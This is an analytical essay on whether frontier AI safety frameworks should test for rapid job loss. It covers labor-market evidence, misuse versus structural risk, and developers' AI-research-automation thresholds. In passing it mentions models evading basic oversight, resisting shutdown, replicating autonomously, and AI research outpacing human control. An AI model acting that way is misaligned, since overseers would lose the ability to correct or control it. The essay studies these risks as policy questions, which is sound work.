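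Before release, developers could also report the computing cost of having an AI system do a day's work to a standard an employer would accept. In Restrepo's model, a person can earn no more than that cost for the same work, so a steep fall in it would be a warning sign before labor's share of income changed.

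## Could rapid job loss cause a catastrophe?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of human influence that would require AI able to replace nearly all human labor. Much less capable AI could cause harm faster if millions of people lost their jobs within a few years, before they could find other work or get public support. Their lost pay could lead to falling demand and unpaid loans, then to a smaller tax base and political instability, and finally to governments too weak or distracted to control AI. Economists have studied the first of these links closely, but the last is almost entirely conjecture.

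### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030, so the US unemployment rate of 4.2% in June 2026 does not refute his forecast.

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists economic disruption as one of five classes of AI risk. The others are AI systems that act against people, misuse for destruction, misuse to seize power, and the indirect effects of very fast change. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks whether it could do severe harm just by taking part peacefully in the world economy.

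He accepts that people found new work after earlier waves of automation. About 90% of Americans once lived on farms, and their descendants moved into factories and then offices. He gives four reasons why AI may be different. It improves faster than people can retrain. It covers so many mental skills that a junior lawyer who loses a job cannot easily switch to finance or consulting, where AI is also taking over entry-level work. Within each field it overtakes weaker workers first, and general ability is harder to change than a particular skill. Finally, developers train away its weaknesses, often within months, which leaves fewer gaps for people to fill.

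The breadth of AI's skills is probably the most important of these, because many people recover from a layoff by moving to a similar job. The claim about gaps has less support so far. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation in which Claude handles every task (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

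Amodei has not proposed testing models for this risk. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and wrote that it might be intrinsic to the technology. He proposed mandatory tests that would let the government block a model, but only for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. For jobs, he recommended better statistics, incentives for employers to keep staff, and income support if the losses prove permanent.

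### What economists expect

Many economists expect much smaller effects on employment, even though they expect AI to improve a great deal. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median member of each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only a small fall in labor force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), which an aging population could explain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists on average gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, and AI experts gave 62%. Since the two groups differ little about the technology, the main dispute is over how the economy will respond.

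Economists in the survey also considered a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030, and gave it a 14% chance. In that scenario, they expected unemployment to rise from 4% to 6%, labor force participation to fall from 62.6% to 59%, and the economy to grow by 3.3% a year (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Amodei thinks growth of 10–20% a year may be possible.

The rapid scenario's 6% unemployment is well below Amodei's 10–20%, but it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Out of every 100 American adults, about 60 have a job today (62.6 × 0.96). In the rapid scenario, about 55.5 would (59 × 0.94). If everyone who had left the labor force were still looking, unemployment would be about 11%, within Amodei's range. Some of those people would have retired anyway, so 11% overstates the effect of AI. Still, if progress is rapid, the two forecasts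 are closer than they first appear.

The economists were also very uncertain. Their forecasts for labor force participation in 2030 under rapid progress ranged from 54.7% at the 10th percentile to 62.3% at the 90th, according to HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an even slower forecast, from a large survey of experts whose estimate for the full automation of labor was 2116. The previous estimate was 2164. The forecast offers little reassurance, because it moved by 48 years between surveys and because mass unemployment would not require full automation.

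### What displaced workers lose

The evidence is strongest for the first link in the chain. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records to follow American men who lost jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005 and compare them with similar men who kept their jobs. The men who lost jobs were 50 or younger and had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees.

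Men who lost their jobs in a recession lost earnings equal to 39% of their old pay in the first year and 15–20% ten to 20 years later. For layoffs in good times, the losses were 25% at first and about 10% in the long run. Discounting future losses by 5% a year, Davis and von Wachter found that the total over 20 years was 1.4 years of former earnings when unemployment was below 6% and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. A wave of AI layoffs could therefore make each layoff more costly by raising unemployment.

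Suppose AI displaces two million workers who earn $70,000 a year, or $140 billion between them. Their total loss would be:

- in good times, $140 billion × 1.4 = $196 billion
- in bad times, $140 billion × 2.8 = $392 billion

The range is therefore roughly $200–390 billion, and the upper figure is a little over 1% of one year's US GDP. The lower figure may be too high for today's labor market. When unemployment was below 5%, the average loss was only 1.06 years of earnings, which would make the total $148 billion. The estimated losses would also be about a quarter smaller if the comparison group included people who left their jobs for other reasons, though Davis and von Wachter think the larger estimates are closer to the truth.

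Amodei's forecast involves many more people. The American labor force is about 170 million, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10–20% would put another 10–27 million people out of work. If each of them lost 2.8 years of pay at the same $70,000 a year, the total loss would be about $2–5 trillion. This is a rough extrapolation, since entry-level workers usually earn less than $70,000 and the study covers no years with unemployment above 10%.

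The estimate also omits people who never get hired, the group in which AI's effects are easiest to see so far. *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (von Wachter, 2020) reviews research finding that starting work in a recession lowers earnings for 10 to 15 years. The estimate also leaves out lower pay for people who keep their jobs, and damage to health. Among mature men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, death rates rose by up to 100% in the near term. If their death rates stayed higher for life, they would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Davis and von Wachter call Pennsylvania a very bad case because its recession was unusually deep.

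However, the estimate ignores unemployment benefits, employers' savings and lower prices for customers. It measures the harm to workers, which is larger than the net cost to society. It also assumes that AI layoffs would resemble earlier ones, after which most people found other work at lower pay. If Amodei is right that AI is a general substitute for labor, many people would not find other work.

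### Spending, loans and taxes

People who lose their pay spend less, which can cause other people to lose their jobs. The few studies of consumption that Davis and von Wachter review mostly find sizable declines soon after a job loss, concentrated among poorer households, but provide no evidence on long-term effects.

Loans could spread the damage from job losses to the rest of the economy. A worker who earns $70,000 a year and pays $24,000 on a mortgage spends about a third of their pay on it. If their earnings fell by 39%, to $42,700, the mortgage would take more than half. If enough borrowers defaulted at once, banks would lose money and lend less to everyone else.

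In the 1930s, American unemployment reached about 25% and thousands of banks failed. But output also fell by about a quarter, whereas firms that automate can produce as much as before with fewer people, so the 1930s do not show that automation would cause a depression. Mass layoffs could still cause one by reducing total demand. The wages firms save go to shareholders, customers or new investment, so demand falls only if the recipients spend or invest less of the money than the workers would have spent. For example, firms might save $100 billion in wages, of which workers would have spent $90 billion. If the new recipients spend or invest $60 billion, demand falls by $30 billion. If the full $100 billion is spent on data centers, demand rises by $10 billion.

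The trade shock of the 2000s gives some evidence of how job losses affect tax revenue. In *AI Will Displace American Workers*, the Lawfare article on "j-risk", Frazier (2024) attributes more than 3.7 million American job losses between 2001 and 2018 to globalization, and describes shrinking populations and tax revenue in communities that lost manufacturing jobs. In Galesburg, Illinois, which lost a Maytag appliance factory in the early 2000s, median household income fell by 27% between 1999 and 2013.

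A town cannot tax a factory that has moved abroad, but a national government can tax the profits of firms that automate and borrow while it changes the tax system. Amodei expects fast growth to provide the money. The danger is greatest if legislators act slowly, or if the profits go to companies in other countries. A country that imported most of its AI could be in much the same position as Galesburg.

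### From unemployment to unstable government

Germany is the usual example of unemployment destroying a democracy. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, as unemployment rose sharply. The United States had comparable unemployment but remained a democracy, electing Franklin Roosevelt, who expanded public support. Spain and Greece both passed 25% unemployment in 2013 and also remained democracies, although new parties disrupted their politics. American unemployment has exceeded 10% twice since 1980, most recently in 2020, when the government sent people money. High unemployment can contribute to a democracy's collapse, but the outcome depends heavily on institutions and on whether people get help.

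Job losses from AI could be harder to withstand than those from a recession if the jobs never came back. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Amodei worries that democracy may fail once the economy no longer needs most people. Past recessions are only a partial guide because they did not remove that need permanently.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred describe three ways in which rapid job loss could increase other existential risks. Skilled people without work might be more willing to use AI to commit atrocities. An authoritarian backlash could destroy the international cooperation needed to control AI. Instability within and between countries could also make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. They cite research on terrorism, authoritarian politics and geopolitical risk for parts of this argument, but nobody has observed mass unemployment weakening a government's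 control of AI. A government facing mass unemployment might relax safety rules to increase growth and tax revenue, or tighten them because voters had turned against the AI companies.

### Could unrest make AI safer?

Sterri and Skjelbred, of the University of Oslo, think the second response could save humanity. In a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, they respond to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who had suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred object that an accident serious enough to serve as a warning may never happen, and that companies could dismiss a small one as a fixable fault. Mass layoffs are harder to dismiss and would also affect people who take little interest in AI safety. Labor movements also have experience organizing across borders.

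The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, politicians can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that AI safety advocates might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labor protections or a universal basic income. They admit this is ethically dubious but consider it less bad than allowing accidents, because society generally lets firms replace workers with machines.

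One objection is that AI could become dangerous before it displaces enough people. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will not keep paying for better models unless companies sell the current ones, so automation should come first. But AI is especially good at writing software, so an AI company could use it to speed up its own research long before most employers had replaced their staff.

The public might also demand the wrong ban for reducing existential risk. Workers lose their jobs when employers use AI, so they have most reason to oppose its use at work, but Sterri and Skjelbred argue that a ban on deployment would probably not stop research into more dangerous systems. Resistance could also fail, as it did when Britain sent troops against the Luddites, who broke textile machines, and mechanization continued. So far AI has mainly reduced the hiring of young people, the kind of slow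 and scattered change that Sterri and Skjelbred expect to produce little resistance. Their argument makes it uncertain whether job loss would raise or lower existential risk, but it is a poor reason to let people suffer the losses without help.

### Catastrophic in itself?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population, or 800 million people, but allows eventual recovery. It includes mass unemployment as a possible cause. Unemployment of 20% in the United States would affect about 34 million people and their families, far below that threshold. The same rate worldwide would leave some 700 million people unemployed, and including their families would bring the total well past 800 million. But losing a job is a much smaller harm than dying, and the paper's historical examples of catastrophes are the Black Death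 and the 1918 flu.

Rapid job loss would still cause some deaths. If ten million displaced workers each lost one year of life, that would equal 250,000 people dying 40 years early. Income support might reduce the toll but probably would not eliminate it, since studies found higher death rates after job loss even in Sweden and Norway, where support is generous.

Rapid job loss could be a catastrophe in itself if it were worldwide and lasting, and if governments failed to share the gains from AI. It would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even a global disaster leaves dispersed populations that may be able to adapt. Job loss is more likely to contribute to an existential catastrophe by making war, misuse or loss of control over AI harder to prevent, but this step of the argument has the least evidence.

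## How does this differ from testing for misuse?

Rapid job loss could be severe enough to deserve assessment, but the tests that developers already run may be a poor fit for it. Most of those tests look for misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates misuse from systemic risks, which arise when a whole society adopts AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts labor market disruption among the systemic risks.

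### Two tests, two decisions

A biological-weapons uplift test measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. In one common design, evaluators recruit people with no specialist training and randomly divide them into two groups. One group can use the model, and the other has only ordinary sources such as textbooks and search engines. Both attempt harmless tasks that stand in for parts of a dangerous project, and experts score the results. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the consensus threshold in general terms as the point where a model significantly helps non-experts create biological threats, compared with other resources they could use.

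In 2025, Claude Opus 4's test scores had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. Anthropic still released it, with extra protections against a narrow set of weapons-related tasks. Customers who used the model for programming or bookkeeping had little reason to notice these protections.

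An occupational task evaluation such as GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, whereas an uplift test compares people who have the model with people who don't. An uplift test therefore measures augmentation, which is the harm when the person is a would-be attacker but is usually the desired outcome when the person is a customer service representative.

The decisions differ even more, because developers advertise high scores on work tests. When Google launched its newest model in September 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented "enterprise knowledge work" as one of the model's main uses.

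### There is no wrongdoer

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's paper on severe harm from AI, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing the AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes. It distinguishes this from structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems. In these cases, changing one person's behavior or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

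The phone company from earlier examples cuts 60 of its 100 representatives after an AI agent takes over 3,000 of its 5,000 daily calls. The company is using the product as the developer intended. It breaks no law and deceives nobody, and its customers may get faster answers.

This changes what a threat model has to contain. For misuse, evaluators ask who might attack, what those people can already do and what they lack. Developers can then test their safeguards by having staff play the attacker. The phone company's case has no attacker for staff to play, so an assessor would instead need economic forecasting to predict how thousands of ordinary employers will respond to a cheaper way of working.

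Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their approach because a developer often cannot address them without new norms or institutions. They do not claim that the risks are small.

### No filter for office work

To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers that flag suspicious conversations, close accounts, and restrict some abilities to vetted users. These safeguards all depend on telling harmful requests from useful ones, at least roughly. If a filter wrongly blocked one legitimate request in a thousand, it would inconvenience some users, such as biology students, but leave the rest of legitimate use unaffected.

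Suppose a customer writes to the phone company about a wrong charge, and the company's software prompts a model to draft a reply. The request is the same whether a representative will check the draft or the company dismissed that representative last month. Neither the model nor, usually, the developer can distinguish the two cases. To protect all 100 jobs, a filter would have to block every call that the agent could resolve, and resolving those calls is the product's purpose.

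The developer could raise its price instead. A representative who earns $20 an hour and answers 50 calls in an eight-hour day costs $3.20 per call. If the developer charged more than that for each resolved call, the company would have no financial reason to replace anyone, but also little reason to buy the agent. A rival could also charge less.

The missing safeguard is clearest in one of the few published proposals for a job-loss threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds for eight kinds of risk. A model crosses the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it is substantially more useful than baseline sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. A system crosses the threshold for socioeconomic disruption if it can eliminate many jobs in a society that has not prepared,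 for example with a basic income or by spreading ownership widely, so that large groups of people fall into poverty with no means to live.

A developer can test whether its model meets the weapons threshold, but whether the model meets the jobs threshold depends on the country. The same model could be tolerable in a country that pays a basic income and intolerable in one that doesn't, and it could cross the threshold after an election without any change to the model. Raman and colleagues add that not every threshold should halt development, since some could trigger closer risk management instead. That makes the proposal more practical, but governments are still responsible for the mitigations it names.

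### One model's share of the harm

Safety frameworks focus on harms that can happen all at once. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that make a risk suitable for these frameworks: the model adds to the danger, the harm is severe and large in scale, it has a credible path to occurring, and it could be instantaneous or irreversible. Labor disruption could easily meet the standard for scale, which includes economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Two million displaced workers could lose about $200–390 billion in earnings, according to the estimate in the previous section.

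Economic disruption is too slow to fit well among the risks that concern the Frontier Model Forum, which give developers too little warning to react. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly argues that other industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that an irreversible global harm would remove the chance to learn. Employers, by contrast, make millions of separate decisions about hiring and layoffs over months or years, and the early ones show up in payroll data while most of the harm is still avoidable. This argument is weaker for the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which might become irreversible before anyone agreed that it was happening.

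Millions of decisions also make it hard to say what any one model contributed. Suppose the phone company's agent runs on the best model available and resolves 3,000 calls a day, while the next-best model would resolve 2,900. Without the leading model, the company would use that one and need 42 representatives instead of 40. The leading model therefore eliminated 60 jobs compared with a world without AI, but only two compared with a world in which only that model is missing.

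Both figures are correct, and misuse assessments face the same choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and warns that each new model can look safe next to existing ones while the total risk becomes unacceptable. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of 13 organizations with safety frameworks consider competitors' models when judging risk. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases go unnoticed and accumulate.

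The essay *Marginal risk is BS* objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. That is a fair way to divide responsibility for a catastrophe. It would also assign 20 of the phone company's 60 jobs to each of three equally good developers. But if one developer withdrew its model, the company would switch to another supplier and still not need the 60 people. Shared responsibility can justify a tax or rule that applies to all three developers, but it gives one of them much less reason to hold back a release.

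After a biological attack, investigators may find the attacker's conversations with a particular model. But when a company reduces hiring after buying several AI products, losing customers and merging two departments, there may be no fact about which model was responsible.

### What a developer can know before release

Misuse tests do not predict attacks exactly. A novice who learns everything a model can teach may still be unable to get materials or laboratory access, so the Frontier Model Forum thinks its biosafety threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, ask whether AI companies' tests measure real danger at all.

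Excess caution does little harm in misuse cases. If Anthropic was too cautious with Opus 4, the result was some unnecessary refusals and engineering work. More importantly, the direction of the effect is clear, since helping an attacker does not make an attack less likely.

Even the direction of the effect on jobs is uncertain, because making representatives more productive can reduce or increase the number of jobs, depending on demand. Prices, company practices and laws can also change after release without any change in the model.

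Part of the method for testing misuse also applies here. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" argument, in which the developer can conclude that a model is safe without added safeguards, in one respect, if it fails tests of the relevant dangerous capability. A model that cannot handle angry customers or network failures will not replace many representatives by itself, whatever the state of the economy. A low score can therefore rule out a good deal of substitution. Substitution becomes possible when a model scores high, but it may still not happen.

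After release, assessors can see how customers use the model. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools that let AI agents get information from other software or act in it. The study treats wide use of tools that take action, across many kinds of task, as a sign of possible effects on labor markets, and it describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far. Usage data like this would show what work firms have started to delegate, which no pre-release test can measure.

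### When the benefit is the harm

Biological knowledge can help people make drugs or weapons. Shah and colleagues want to block only the misuse so that everyone else keeps the benefits. An AI developer can often do this because the two uses involve different people with different purposes.

Labor substitution can't be divided into harmful and legitimate uses in the same way, because a single use can both save money and cost people their income. At $20 an hour, 60 full-time representatives earn about $2.4 million a year. If an AI agent handles their 3,000 daily calls at 50 cents each, the company pays about $375,000 a year instead. It saves roughly $2 million, which may go to customers through lower prices or to shareholders. If all 60 people quickly found other jobs at 15% less pay, they would lose a total of $360,000 a year, far less than the company saved. If none of them found work, they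 would lose all $2.4 million, more than the company saved.

The model did the same thing in both cases. An assessor who counted only the harm would recommend against a change that, with some compensation, could leave almost everyone better off. Safety assessments usually count only harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts an international safety standard, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, with a general standard that also covers opportunities. The paper favors the safety definition for frontier AI. That definition is sensible for weapons, but for automation it would count the lost wages and not the lower phone bills.

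### Google's method applied to jobs

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) illustrates these problems together because it covers the whole path from capability to release. Google first asks how much the model adds to expected harm compared with a baseline without generative AI. Its early warning tests feed into "alert thresholds", set slightly below the dangerous level to give the company time to prepare.

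If a model reaches the dangerous level, Google applies safeguards and then estimates the risk that remains. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what similar models are already available to the public. If other models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the added risk of releasing its own probably low. Google can release the model once it judges the remaining increase in risk acceptable.

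Suppose Google applied this to the phone company's agent, and to thousands of firms like it:

1. Compared with a world without generative AI, the model accounts for 60 lost jobs at this firm alone. Across the economy, that could amount to severe harm, so the model might well reach the threshold.
2. Google then looks for safeguards and finds none that would leave a useful product, so the residual risk equals the original risk.
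3. Rivals sell nearly the same ability with no safeguards against job loss either. Measured against their models, the agent accounts for two jobs, and the added risk looks low.
4. The record of past harm is also reassuring, because AI has not yet caused large job losses across the economy.

Google would probably approve the release, and each of its rivals could approve its own by the same reasoning. Total displacement could then grow with every release without any company finding a problem in its own assessment. If Google dropped the comparison with rivals, the model would be over the threshold with no safeguard available, and Google could release it only by making it less useful.

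Limiting the scope of release is the only item on Google's list that could help with effects on jobs. A developer might sell an agent to a few firms first and measure what happened to their staff. That would improve the evidence, but it would only delay the wider effect on jobs until the developer sold the agent to everyone.

### Where the contrast is overstated

Biological weapons are the easiest case for a misuse test, but some risks that developers already assess look more like job loss. Google's framework includes harmful manipulation, the danger that someone will use a model to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale. There may be no single harmful event, and a persuasive message about vaccines can be so similar to a manipulative one that a simple filter can't tell them apart. Google calls its threshold for this risk exploratory, and justifies lighter security partly on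 the grounds that the harm is slower and society can defend itself.

Google still tests for manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that, according to a company representative, these tests include studies with human participants. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but its tests of misuse safeguards cover only the latter two. This may just be because the model did not reach the manipulation threshold.

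Loss of control over AI does not require a malicious user either. Google watches for models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. It judges the danger from the model's abilities and tendencies and the company's defenses. Filtering dangerous topics would not be enough to prevent a loss of control.

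The evidence for AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control is not clearly better than the evidence for large-scale labor impacts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* puts all three in the same class, as risks with unclear but growing evidence. So it would be inconsistent for developers to exclude job loss just because it is gradual, uncertain or hard to filter.

The better reason is that developers want to prevent every instance of manipulation or loss of control, and can train a model against both without destroying its value. They can't do the same for labor substitution, because the tasks that displace workers are the ones customers want the model to do. A phone company, for example, would have no use for an agent trained not to resolve calls.

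### Gate, indicator and input

The comparison rules out an ordinary pass/fail test for release. A developer whose model failed would have no safeguard to add and could not tell whether employment would rise or fall, and customers could usually buy a similar model elsewhere. The one exception is a model far ahead of its rivals. If a new model could resolve 4,500 of the phone company's calls and its best rival could resolve 2,900, the company would need ten representatives with the new model and 42 with the rival. Delaying a model with that large a lead in many occupations could postpone a large shock, though only until rivals caught up, and the delay would help only if governments used the time to prepare.

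Work tests are still useful in other assessments, such as whether a model could earn enough to keep copies of itself running. A developer can monitor and block unauthorized replication, unlike job loss.

A risk indicator would also still be useful, but it should describe the whole market rather than one company's model. For each occupation, an assessor could report how much human time the best available AI saves and at what price, always compared with the same pre-AI baseline so that the cumulative effect of small steps is visible. Nobody would have to decide which developer caused which layoff. Assessors could then look for changes in hiring in occupations with high scores, since substitution is still unlikely where scores are low. One developer could supply part of the data, but it would not see its rivals' sales or its customers' payrolls, so a government or an independent institute would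 have to compile the indicator.

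## Why do safety frameworks track AI research but not other work?

Developers' safety frameworks already include thresholds for labor substitution in one occupation, AI research. This risk domain, usually called AI research automation, covers the possibility that AI could replace the researchers and engineers who build it. Developers track it because they worry that AI that does its own research could improve too fast for anyone to keep it under control, not because of the job losses.

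### Thresholds for one occupation

Three of the leading developers define the danger in different ways:

- OpenAI has two levels in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of that would be either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
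- Anthropic has one threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026. Its models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.
- Google has two levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026. A model reaches one if its use has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the other if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost.

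OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still used the same two levels in September.

OpenAI's High level describes augmentation, whereas replacing Anthropic's research staff or a Google team would be labor substitution. Anthropic and Google also have conditions that depend on how fast AI is actually improving, which testing a model cannot measure.

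Anthropic's cost limit is generous. If a research engineer costs the company $1 million a year, a model that did the same work for $5 million would still fall within it. That makes sense if the worry is speed, since a company racing its rivals might well pay the difference. But the phone company in earlier sections pays its representatives $3.20 per call and would not buy an AI agent that cost $16 per call. A threshold for predicting job losses would need a much lower cost limit.

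Anthropic defines a doubling of progress as two normal years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective computing power then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, and two such years' progress in one would be a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling progress is much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done, because twice as much research work does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

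In July, Anthropic also decided not to count a speedup that only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, and AI brought it back to normal, the company would not consider the threshold crossed. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been difficult to define.

### How AI research became a separate category

The first frameworks, from 2023, focused more on AI acting on its own. Anthropic's had a threshold for autonomous replication, and OpenAI's grouped self-improvement, replication and long independent tasks under "Model Autonomy".

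Google listed AI research and autonomy as separate domains in its first framework in May 2024. Anthropic added an AI research threshold that October and demoted replication to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests. OpenAI followed in April 2025. It said that self-improvement posed a distinct risk and needed different tests, and that its threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough for the same scrutiny.

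For a while, Anthropic had a threshold that resembled a test for an ordinary job. A model would meet it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would have liked.

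Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its whole policy and removed the entry-level threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund write that crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy, they explain, only recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" for safety at the remaining, higher threshold. They add that Anthropic dropped language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

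Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the old policy had created a perverse incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could be very expensive. They were at first rather negative about the new version but came to think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will really do than to make a promise it won't keep. A threshold for customer service or accounting would create the same incentive, because admitting that a model had crossed it could reduce the developer's sales.

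### Why speed is the danger

OpenAI says it tracks AI research because faster research could produce new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the AI, more quickly than its oversight could identify and reduce them. Its example of a Critical speedup is making an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If safety staff needed eight weeks to test a model and build safeguards, they would finish 12 weeks before the next generation at the 2024 pace, but at the faster pace two more generations would have arrived by the time they finished.

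Anthropic argues more broadly that faster AI research could very quickly bring on every other threat in its policy, such as new biological weapons. Google worries that someone who stole a model that automates AI research, and had enough computing power, might soon have abilities far beyond Google's other thresholds, with no effective defense against them.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates when AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating. A better model supplies more research labor, which increases the total research effort, which produces a still better model. Replacing the researchers would not be enough to keep progress accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power, because each step in this loop would also have to be strong enough.

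The step from labor to effort may be the weak point, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for computers. Davidson thinks AI has already made research about twice as fast without reaching this limit, which rules out the most pessimistic views of the limit. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later, and he thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

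### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has published the criteria it uses to decide which capabilities to track. The risk has to meet all five:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
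4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to repair it.

AI research meets some of these criteria more easily than others. Nothing available in 2021 could have replaced a research team, so the risk is clearly net new. There is a causal path to severe harm, but it depends on what later models can do. OpenAI calls the risk only "potentially" irremediable.

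Measurement is the weakest point, and OpenAI itself describes the acceleration it fears as "hard-to-track". The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that the company never defines a generational improvement or specifies how many months "several" means. It also argues that the Critical threshold comes too late. Seven months at five times the 2024 pace would add up to 35 months of progress before OpenAI had to stop.

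Harm from general labor substitution is more plausible than harm from AI research, at least if the harm is lost income. Economists have followed displaced workers for 20 years and measured their losses, whereas nobody has observed an AI company losing control because its research went too fast. The longer path from job loss to a loss of human influence is about as speculative as the path from automated research to catastrophe.

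Labor substitution also meets the severity criterion if lost earnings count as economic damage, since two million displaced workers could lose $200–390 billion. OpenAI does not say whether it would subtract the gains to employers and customers, which could exceed the lost earnings.

Job loss from AI is a net new harm if it is described by the range of occupations affected at once, but not if it is described by the number of jobs lost. Globalization eliminated millions of jobs in the United States without AI. No tool available in 2021 could have displaced workers in law, accounting, programming and customer service at the same time.

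I think labor doesn't meet the measurement criterion with today's tests, because the same score could go with more jobs or fewer. AI research has a similar gap between tasks and results, but developers can partly close it by watching their own progress.

Ordinary job loss also fails the fifth criterion, because it builds up over months or years and governments can replace much of the lost income. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might meet it, because people could lose the power to reverse that loss.

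No single version of the labor risk clearly meets all five criteria. The evidence is strongest for lost income, but that harm is slow and mostly repairable. A permanent loss of influence would be irremediable, but how AI would cause it is much less certain, and no existing model test measures it.

OpenAI also has a second list, for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. These "Research Categories" include autonomous replication and nuclear weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. Labor substitution would fit there fairly well, and listing it would not hold back any release. The five criteria therefore explain why OpenAI has no threshold for job loss, but not why labor substitution is missing from the second list.

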